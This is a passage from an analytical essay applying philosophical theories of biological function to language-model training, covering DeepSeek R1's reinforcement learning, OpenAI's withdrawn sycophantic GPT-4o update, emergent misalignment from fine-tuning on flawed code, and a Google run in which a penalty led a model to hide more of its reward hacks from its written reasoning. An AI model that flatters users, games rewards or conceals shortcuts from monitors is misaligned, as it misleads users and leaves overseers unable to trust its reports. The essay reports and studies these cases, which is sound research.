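Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data, and derive that a disturbance affects the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment training, a small amount of new data would damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation applies to a model fitted to all the datasets together, whereas developers fine-tune in stages and often leave the earlier data out, so it supports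 the weighting rule less than it seems to.

Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that training changes a model more when the model gave the data a lower probability. If the model gives the next word a probability of 0.1, the push towards that word is proportional to 0.9, and if it gives 0.4, to 0.6. The most positive models should therefore change fastest when trained on negative reviews, whatever happened in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports a consistent finding, that the examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions do most to undo its alignment. The simpler explanation doesn't explain why the most positive models ended up the least positive. But negative reviews also teach a model to be negative, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate a return to old behaviour from new learning.

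Luo and colleagues' results suggest why a return can be so quick. If the old mechanism is intact, retraining only has to remove the suppression. Pale moths likewise became common again in cleaner air because the genes for pale wings had never disappeared from the population.

### Persistence without maintaining selection

The fact that an ability survives is weak evidence that training has been maintaining it. The bilingual model could still handle French for a while, although nothing was rewarding it for doing so. Fine-tuning on conversations left Llama-7B's accuracy on the box task at 67 per cent. The conversations may have rewarded retrieval, or the training may have been too short or too gentle to damage the circuit.

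An ability can also last because developers keep the model close to its earlier state, as they do with the reference penalty. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments, mostly on small models, in which adding pretraining text to fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting. Adding text the model had generated also worked. Real text maintains the function of prediction, as InstructGPT's pretraining term did, while the model's own text, like the penalty, only preserves what was already there. An ability could therefore survive with either kind of text.

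Some apparent persistence may come from averaging. A model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same score as before, so *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts questions that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right.

To show maintaining selection, researchers would have to compare an ability that training rewards with a similar one that it does not, and keep training until the unrewarded one decays. The bilingual experiment comes close, because English and French shared one network and underwent the same noisy updates, but only English survived. Training on English text probably maintained it. For the box circuit, researchers could fine-tune one copy of the model on text that requires retrieval and another on text that does not. If both copies still found the apple after the same number of steps, we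 could not infer what the circuit is for from its survival.

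## A reasoning model and the amount of training behind each function

The weighting rule should be easier to apply to a language model than to an eye, because developers record how they train their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed training records for two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

### Answers that a program can check

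*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It was trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The model received a reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and it could receive a separate reward for laying out its working in the required format. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Guo and colleagues avoided using a reward model for these problems because a model trained against one for a long time tends to learn to exploit it.

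At each step of training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ignoring the format reward, if only one of the 16 answers is right, its *A* is 3.87 and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If eight are right, *A* is 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

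Reinforcement learning already fits Garson's idea of selection better than pretraining does, and this scoring adds direct competition. The scores in a group add up to zero, so one answer can score above zero only if another scores below it. But the answers disappear after each step, leaving only their effect on the weights.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, far above the average for human competitors. Its answers became much longer, and it began to write "wait" and go back over its earlier reasoning, although nobody had given it examples of this after pretraining.

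R1-Zero also developed a habit of sometimes switching between English and Chinese in the middle of its working. Web pages and books seldom do this, so a switch is usually a bad prediction by the standard of pretraining. By the standard of reinforcement learning, it doesn't matter as long as the final answer is right. Switching may even have helped, since performance fell slightly when Guo and colleagues later rewarded a model for keeping to one language. They suspect that the habit came from pretraining on text in both languages, in which case reinforcement learning may only have left it in place.

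R1, the more polished model, went through a longer training process. Guo and colleagues first trained it on a few thousand worked answers, many rewritten from R1-Zero's, and then used reinforcement learning. Next they had the model write many new answers, kept the correct and readable ones, and trained it further on about 600,000 of these. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. Philosophers who limit functions to things that are copied may accept functions in R1 more readily than in R1-Zero, because the developers discarded bad answers and trained the model to reproduce good ones.

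### What each stage cost

Training R1 from its base model cost $294,000, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. Pretraining the base model cost $5.576 million according to *Olmo 3* (2025), or about $5.3 million according to the research group Epoch AI, which counted 2.66 million chip-hours at $2 each. Pretraining therefore accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the total cost.

Its share of the computation was probably larger still, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's capacity, and pretraining 15 to 35 per cent.

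Leading developers have since reversed this balance. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still described spending on reinforcement learning as "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, combined, divide their compute. Post-training's share rises from 5 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67 per cent to 7 per cent. Post-training now looks much less "marginal" than Grindrod thought, at least in the compute it uses.

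These are shares of everything the two companies compute, including answers to users' questions, so they do not show how much compute went into any one model. But Cursor, a maker of coding tools, disclosed that it had used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that as a developer's total compute budget grows, reinforcement learning should get a larger share of it.

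But much of this compute is not used for selection. Lambert lists some of its uses, including generating very long answers, running other models to grade them, and monitoring, which OpenAI says uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors. At Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes. Longer attempts use more compute but do not necessarily make selection stronger, just as a breeder who keeps chickens twice as long before choosing among them buys more feed but does not necessarily select more strongly.

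Some compute also goes into versions that the developers discard. *Olmo 3* describes a test of four learning rates for training on example answers, with 256 chips working on each for 36 hours. If the developers kept one of the four versions, three quarters of that compute did not train the final model's weights. But picking the best of four models is itself selection, of a kind that even a strict theorist might recognise.

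### Other measures of optimization

We can also measure optimization by the amount of text used, by how far a stage changes the model's predictions or weights, or by the information in the feedback. The table compares R1's two main stages. The cost given for reinforcement learning covers all of R1's training after pretraining, the amounts of text and information are for R1-Zero, and the divergence figures are illustrative.

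| Measure | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5.6 million | $0.3 million |
| Text read or written | 14.8 trillion tokens | at most 0.21 trillion tokens |
| Divergence from the earlier model, per token | about 9.5 nats | about 0.12 nats |
| Information in the feedback | about 43 trillion bits | at most 5.3 million bits |

In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Even if every answer had reached the limit, the total would have been less than 1.5 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

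Divergence here is the same measure as in the reference penalty. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has an uncertainty of about ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If pretraining reduces the uncertainty to 2 nats, the model has moved 9.5 nats from where it started. Suppose reinforcement learning then changes one token in 25, each time making the model certain of a token that the base model gave a 5 per cent chance. Each change contributes ln 20, or 3 nats, so the average across all tokens is 0.12 nats per token.

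Guo and colleagues replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the reference penalty measured how far the model had moved since the last replacement, not how far it had moved from the pretrained model. A moving reference also does less to preserve what pretraining selected than InstructGPT's fixed one did. Some newer recipes, such as the one in *Budget Internalization* (2026), have no reference penalty.

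Pretraining also accounts for more of the change in weights, since it set nearly all of the base model's 671 billion weights. Reinforcement learning may need to change very little. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports training a model to reason by adjusting only 13 numbers. But the size of a change in weights is a poor measure of selection, because weights can drift at random, as they seem to have done in Luo and colleagues' experiments, and a tiny change can have a large effect if the rest of the network responds to it.

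### How much a reward can teach

The amount of information in a pass or fail depends on how predictable the result is. If a proportion *p* of a model's answers are right, each result carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit when half the answers are right, which is the most it can carry on average. When only 1 per cent are right, it carries an average of 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. If the model always fails, its failures carry no information.

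A token of text usually carries more information than a graded answer. If the model's loss on a token is 2 nats, the token carries 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 bits. A page of 500 tokens carries about 1,400 bits, so a developer would have to grade at least 1,400 answers to give the model as much information. If we assume an average loss of 2 nats for all of pretraining, the 14.8 trillion tokens carried about 43 trillion bits. The 5.3 million results that R1-Zero received carried at most 5.3 million bits, and the format rewards could at most have doubled that. Without the format rewards, the ratio of information is about 8 million to one, while the ratio of costs was only about 19 to one.

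These totals are upper bounds on what the feedback could teach the model, which may have learned less. Each digit of a random telephone number carries 3.3 bits, but reading the number doesn't help anyone predict the next one. A reward may only repeat information from earlier rewards. The information may also be unusable, a possibility that *Verification with Transfer* (2026) takes into account. For example, an encrypted book contains every word of the original but is useless to a reader without the key.

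*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* also argues in favour of rewards that most of the information in a text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas a reward is entirely about the task. Even if we counted only the relevant bits, pretraining would still have supplied more than the rewards did unless fewer than one bit in 8 million was relevant to mathematics, programming or logic, and Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code.

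A small amount of information can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. One bit can switch a bilingual model's answers from English to French, changing every word, although that bit doesn't supply the model's knowledge of French. So a stage of training can be important even when there is a tight bound on the information it provides.

### Why the measures disagree

For R1-Zero, every measure so far favours pretraining. The weighting rule would therefore make text prediction the standard for judging the model, and switching languages would count as a failure even when it led to the right answer. This is odd, because the developers had just spent 10,400 steps rewarding the model for right answers.

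The leading developers' 2026 models probably used more compute in post-training than in pretraining, but the feedback in pretraining probably still provided more information. Longer tasks widen the difference between these two measures, because an attempt at a software task may take an hour and a half of computing and yield only a pass or fail. Graders can give more detailed scores, but these would have to be enormously more informative to close a gap of millions to one.

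The verdict can therefore depend on factors unrelated to what training favours. Two developers could use the same base model and reward the same answers, but one could make its model write ten times as much before answering. If the amount of training is measured by compute, the model that writes more could be for getting answers right while the other is still for predicting text.

We might do better to measure results, as breeders do when they weigh chickens. On AIME, pretraining took the model from roughly zero to 15.6 per cent, and reinforcement learning added another 62 points. By this measure, reinforcement learning contributed more, but mainly because AIME tests what reinforcement learning was meant to improve. Pretraining would account for almost all of the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Even on a mathematics test, the gain from reinforcement learning depends on how many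 tries the model gets.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 2 per cent of its tries. After reinforcement learning, it solves one in 80 per cent of its tries and never solves the other. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 40 per cent of the test on average, and the base model solves 2 per cent. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model has a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of solving each, while the trained model can solve only one of the two.

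Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They gave base models and their trained versions many tries at mathematics problems, and made similar comparisons for programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with only a few tries, but the base models overtook them when given more, typically tens or hundreds in mathematics. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

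Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In one such check, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. They found that the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable for the base models. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

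On this view, pretraining explains why the model can solve a problem, and reinforcement learning explains why it usually does. Under the explanatory rule, prediction would then rank first if we ask about the ability, and giving right answers would rank first if we ask about its reliability. Reinforcement learning would resemble natural selection as Sober described it, because it would sort what another process had produced.

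Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and focused too much on mathematics. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every try. If the original really could not solve them, reinforcement learning helps to explain the ability as well as its reliability, and the explanatory rule can rank right answers first for both. But their starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so the result does not directly show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Repeated failure is also imperfect evidence of inability, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 97 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

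*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the usual method might fail to create abilities. The method can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A group of 16 answers has about a 15 per cent chance of containing a right one if one answer in 100 is right, but only a 0.16 per cent chance if one in 10,000 is right. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks, can take a model past this limit. If that works, the explanation of the new ability has to include the curriculum as well as both stages of training.

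Learning to do familiar steps more reliably can also make new solutions possible. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a trillion tries. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed in 13 per cent of tries. The base model could already do every step, but nobody would have seen it finish the proof. This example is much like Neander's argument that cumulative selection helps to create traits, and it makes the dispute between Yue and colleagues and their critics partly a matter of degree. Under the explanatory rule, both stages of training would explain the ability to complete the proof.

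### A few decisive words

A newer experiment shows more clearly what reinforcement learning adds. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used it to train a small base model on mathematics, and accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers again, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This affected only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but it raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, which is about 90 per cent of the gain from training.

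A method designed to make the base model's likeliest answers even likelier brought no consistent improvement on AIME, so that effect alone does not explain the gain. Removing the randomness from the base model's choices at the points of disagreement was not enough either. When Zhang and colleagues started the base model's answers with the trained model's usual first word and then used the base model's most probable token at those points, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent.

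That first word was "Alright". Making the base model begin with it, with no other help, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the full gain. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss functions, but one possible explanation for this gain is that "Alright" often comes before careful, informal working in the pretraining text, so the base model predicts that kind of text after it. Reinforcement learning may then have favoured the word because it prompts the model to use an ability built in pretraining.

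If so, the explanatory rule gives different answers for different parts of the same solution. Pretraining explains most of the algebra, and reinforcement learning explains why the model chose to check a result or try another method. Reinforcement learning contributes more than 4 per cent suggests, because everything the model writes depends on what came before, so a few changes can redirect the rest of the solution. With these changes, the base model's answers became almost twice as long.

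Comparisons between models built on the same base also show how much post-training can add. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built its later reasoning models o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's base model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it cannot show what that stage adds. According to figures from the same article, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. We have to cite post-training to explain why o3 does better than GPT-4o, but we can't tell from the index whether o3 gained new abilities or became more reliable at using old ones.

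A habit that arose through reinforcement learning may not be one that the rewards favoured. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding right answers does not ensure that the model's written reasoning plays an important part in producing them. Some of R1-Zero's working, including its frequent use of "wait", could therefore be a by-product, like the sound of the heart. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting such words into the base model's answers by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. This is weak evidence of a by-product, because "wait" may help only when it comes just after a mistake. A better test would be to remove the word where the trained model writes it and see whether the model gets fewer answers right.

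## The withdrawn GPT-4o update and whether the latest training decides

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI considered it a safety problem. The case is a good test of the modern-history rule because OpenAI described what it had changed in the latest training.

### How the update became flattering

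OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training. Developers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The changes in the withdrawn update concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

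*R* = *w* × primary score + (1 − *w*) × user score.

Suppose a candid answer has a primary score of 1 and a user score of 0.4, while a flattering answer has scores of 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher combined score if *w* is above about 0.56. If *w* starts at 0.65 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.05, any one change still leaves the candid answer ahead, 0.76 to 0.72. All three together lower *w* to 0.5, which puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.70.

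The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. But no test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

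### Whether pleasing users was the update's function

Under the modern-history rule, pleasing users was probably one of the model's functions, because the thumbs-up reward made answers more likely because users liked them. The primary reward still favoured other things, which gave the model other functions. If a user wanted praise for a bad plan, pleasing them conflicted with those other functions, and the rule doesn't rank them.

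This verdict assumes that flattery helped to earn the reward and did not merely accompany something else that did. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, study how training can spread a trait that the reward does not target. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. The change in the proportion of answers with the trait is then

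Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

Suppose that 20 per cent of answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.5 and the probability of the other answers by 0.875. The covariance between flattery and the multiplier is 0.1, so the proportion of flattering answers rises to 30 per cent. But the covariance would be the same if users had been rewarding a warm tone that usually came with flattery, so even a complete record of it would not show what training had selected flattery for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which is closer to what a theory of function requires.

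In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and included a suggested answer in each question. They rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, it did not.

Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking, but the model may have been rewarded for the copying itself. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that can't reliably work out the sum does better by copying a suggestion that is right half the time. Copying would then have been selected because it produced correct answers, as the frog's snapping at small black things was selected because it caught flies. A wrong suggestion is like a pellet that fools the frog. GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward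 was for approval itself, so by that standard an answer that flattered a user into approving was a success.

The withdrawal ended the model's use but did not change its training. If OpenAI still has the weights, they have the same training history as before, so it is misleading to say that pleasing users was briefly the model's function. The restored version never went through the update's training, so it gained no function from it. But it may already have had the function of pleasing users to some extent, because OpenAI's first explanation describes thumbs-up ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models.

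Under the explanatory rule, the added reward matters most if we ask why the update flattered people more than the previous version did. If we ask why it could flatter anyone, pretraining matters more, since people often praise one another in writing. The weighting rule would probably rank pleasing users far below predicting text, because most measures of optimization favour pretraining. That ranking may fairly describe how the model came to be, but it does little to explain the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw the update.

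### Narrow training with broad effects

The thumbs-up reward applied to conversations in general, but a much narrower last stage of training can also change a model's behaviour broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some of these answers called for wiping out humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

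The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and also by reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. A reward carries little information, so they suggest that this training may draw on something the model already represents. They found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers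 less harmful.

None of the programming examples rewarded harmful answers on other subjects. Under the modern-history rule, then, the fine-tuning gave the model the function of writing flawed code, and its wider malice looks like a by-product. The internal pattern behind the malice, however, may have a function of its own. Nadaf located a similar pattern in a model before any harmful fine-tuning and blocked it while training the model on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Blocking the similar pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. This is a drawback for developers, but it suggests that the pattern helped with the task and that training strengthened it for that reason. If so, its recent function is to help produce bad advice of the kind in the training data, and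 it causes harm elsewhere because it is not specific to one subject. Nadaf tested only one model.

The pattern may be a product of pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, induced emergent misalignment in four open models, at rates of 17 to 35 per cent. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns responsible, and found many stories about villains and domination. Models did not reliably become misaligned when fine-tuned on those documents, but they did when fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material. The stories may therefore explain why a model can speak like a villain, but not why it starts doing so. Nadaf leaves the pattern's origin open because the model studied there had already been through post-training.

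Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Similarly, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in reasoning models can direct different problems to different strategies found in the pretraining data. Under the explanatory rule, both findings favour pretraining if we ask where a behaviour came from, and the last stage if we ask why the model now uses it.

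"Misalignment" may be more than one trait. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. They also report that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Anyone assigning a function therefore needs to say which behaviour or internal pattern it belongs to.

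### A penalty applied by mistake

In October 2026 Google reported that a penalty for reward hacks had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacks are shortcuts that get a good score without doing the task properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which was not part of any released model, words linked to reward hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs fairly measure the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from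 about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is better evidence of selection than a covariance because it shows what happened without the pressure. It supports the claim that the penalty made the model less open, but not the claim that the penalty increased hacking.

Under the modern-history rule, leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning may have become a function, because reasoning that omitted them avoided the penalty. Google's developers wanted the opposite, but selection can occur without anyone wanting its results. If functions come from designers' intentions, as some critics of the selected-effects theory hold, the omission was just a fault. A defender of the modern-history rule cannot dismiss the penalty as a mistake without adding intentions to the rule.

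### Whether a short last stage can count for less

A defender might instead say that the last stage was too small to matter. There were only 6,000 examples of flawed code, and Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the resulting misalignment by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. It would be strange if those 200 examples cancelled every function the model had gained before, and stranger still if a single training step that rewarded rhyming answers made writing verse the function of a chatbot.

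Neither Godfrey-Smith nor Griffiths has to accept this. Griffiths's recent past is long enough for a fish's eyes to keep their function through a few years of muddy water. 200 examples may suppress a behaviour without removing the mechanism behind it, in which case the mechanism keeps its older function. Traits can last long after training for them stops. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave models a trait by training them on text about owls, then trained each new generation on numbers produced by the one before. The trait appeared in 56 per cent of tested answers in the first of these generations and 21 per cent in the tenth. The original model showed it in none of 300 answers.

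If the period that counts as recent is long enough, the chatbot would keep all its earlier functions after the single step of rhyming, but it would also have the function of writing verse. A defender could reply that, on Godfrey-Smith's definition, recent selection must help to explain why the trait exists now, and a step that changed almost nothing does very little to explain that. This reply discounts a stage for having little effect, however much training it involved, so it gives no reason to discount the 6,000 examples of flawed code, which had a large effect.

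"Almost nothing" is also a matter of degree, so the defender needs either a threshold or a ranking. The modern-history rule can stop a brief last stage from erasing older functions on its own, without the weighting rule. Griffiths's period depends on an amount, the number of variants that biologists would expect, but only to decide when a function ends. To treat the newest function as less important than an older one, a defender has to compare how much each history contributed, and that requires the weighting rule.

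### Weights that no longer change

Once developers release a model, they often leave its weights unchanged and run exact copies on many machines. In the earlier cavefish calculation, Griffiths's period grew longer as mutations became rarer. Exact copying produces no variants, however many copies there are, so the period never ends. Developers can still change the model's behavior by editing its instructions, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night, but this does not create variation in the weights.

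The meaning of "recent" for such a model depends on how we measure time. If we count opportunities for the weights to change, no time passes after training ends, and the last stage is as recent ten years later as it was on the day of release. This seems natural, since a wheat seed keeps its functions however long it stays in a freezer. But it also means that a released model can never have a vestige. If post-training taught a model to use a booking website that later closed, the ability would keep its function for as long as the weights existed. If Griffiths's period has no end, it also includes pretraining, so the last stage has no priority over the first.

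If we count years instead, the model's functions eventually lapse, because nothing has been selecting its weights. Godfrey-Smith accepted that traits that survive by inertia may have no functions, and exact copying is a clear case of inertia. A model that got a sum wrong would then be malfunctioning in its first year but perhaps not in its tenth, even if people were still using it for sums. Letting functions lapse makes sense for animals, because their traits tend to decay when selection stops maintaining them. A stored copy of a model doesn't decay like this, so its functions would lapse without any change in the model.

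### Choosing which models to keep

Developers continue to select, but among whole models. In about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after testing candidates for each. Competing versions use the same computers and serve the same users, so they may satisfy Garson's condition that members of a population draw on a common resource. If they do, Garson's idea of differential retention would apply, and a version would gain a function by doing something that leads developers to keep it instead of another.

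On this reading, the April update went through two rounds of selection after its training. OpenAI launched it partly because users in the trial liked it, so this round selected for pleasing users. OpenAI then withdrew it for flattering users and restored the earlier version because its behaviour was more balanced. The restored version would have gained the function of giving balanced answers, although its weights had not changed. That is odd but not absurd, since on any historical theory two identical things can have different functions.

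A more serious problem is that this selection is very coarse. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it also withdrew the changes to memory and the fresher data, whether or not anything was wrong with them. A choice between two versions can give functions only to the traits that caused the choice, and developers may never learn which internal mechanisms those were. Most of what training built would have no function from this selection.

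Griffiths's period could also be long. Suppose, as in the cavefish calculation, that a useless trait needs 100 variants to degenerate, and that each major update supplies one. At five updates a year, the period would last 20 years. Developers test more versions than they release, which would shorten it. But they also choose what to change, so nobody can estimate the rate of new variants the way biologists estimate mutation rates.

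### Whether the trait is still useful

Schwartz's continuing-usefulness account combines past selection with a recent contribution to survival and reproduction. Schwartz meant it for traits that no longer vary. To apply it to a model, we have to count staying in service as survival and being copied as reproduction. A chatbot's ability to answer questions correctly then keeps its function after training ends, because training rewarded correct answers and those answers are a reason to keep the chatbot running.

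The account can also settle some conflicts between the two stages of training. Pretraining favoured "Sydney" as the next answer on a quiz sheet full of mistakes, but giving that answer does little to keep a chatbot in service. Predicting a writer's mistakes would therefore no longer be one of the chatbot's functions, while writing fluent sentences still would be. This result does not depend on which stage came last or how much training each involved.

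The account's answer is less stable for flattery. Pleasing users helped the April update reach the public and, within days, led OpenAI to withdraw it. Whether flattery was useful "recently" depends on which of those days we count. If OpenAI had not noticed the problem, flattery might have kept attracting users, and so kept its function, even if it harmed them. As with fast growth in broilers, a trait can persist without benefiting those it affects.

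Researchers keep some models because they misbehave. Nadaf studied three published models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and calls such models "organisms". Their training did not reward harmful answers on unrelated subjects, but those answers make the models useful for studying emergent misalignment. If a choice about which models to keep counts as selection, giving such answers has become one of their functions, much as causing cancer may be a function of the gene that scientists put into oncomice. Schwartz's account would give the same result, since the harmful answers are also why researchers continue to copy these models. A copy that answered every unrelated question harmlessly would then be malfunctioning.
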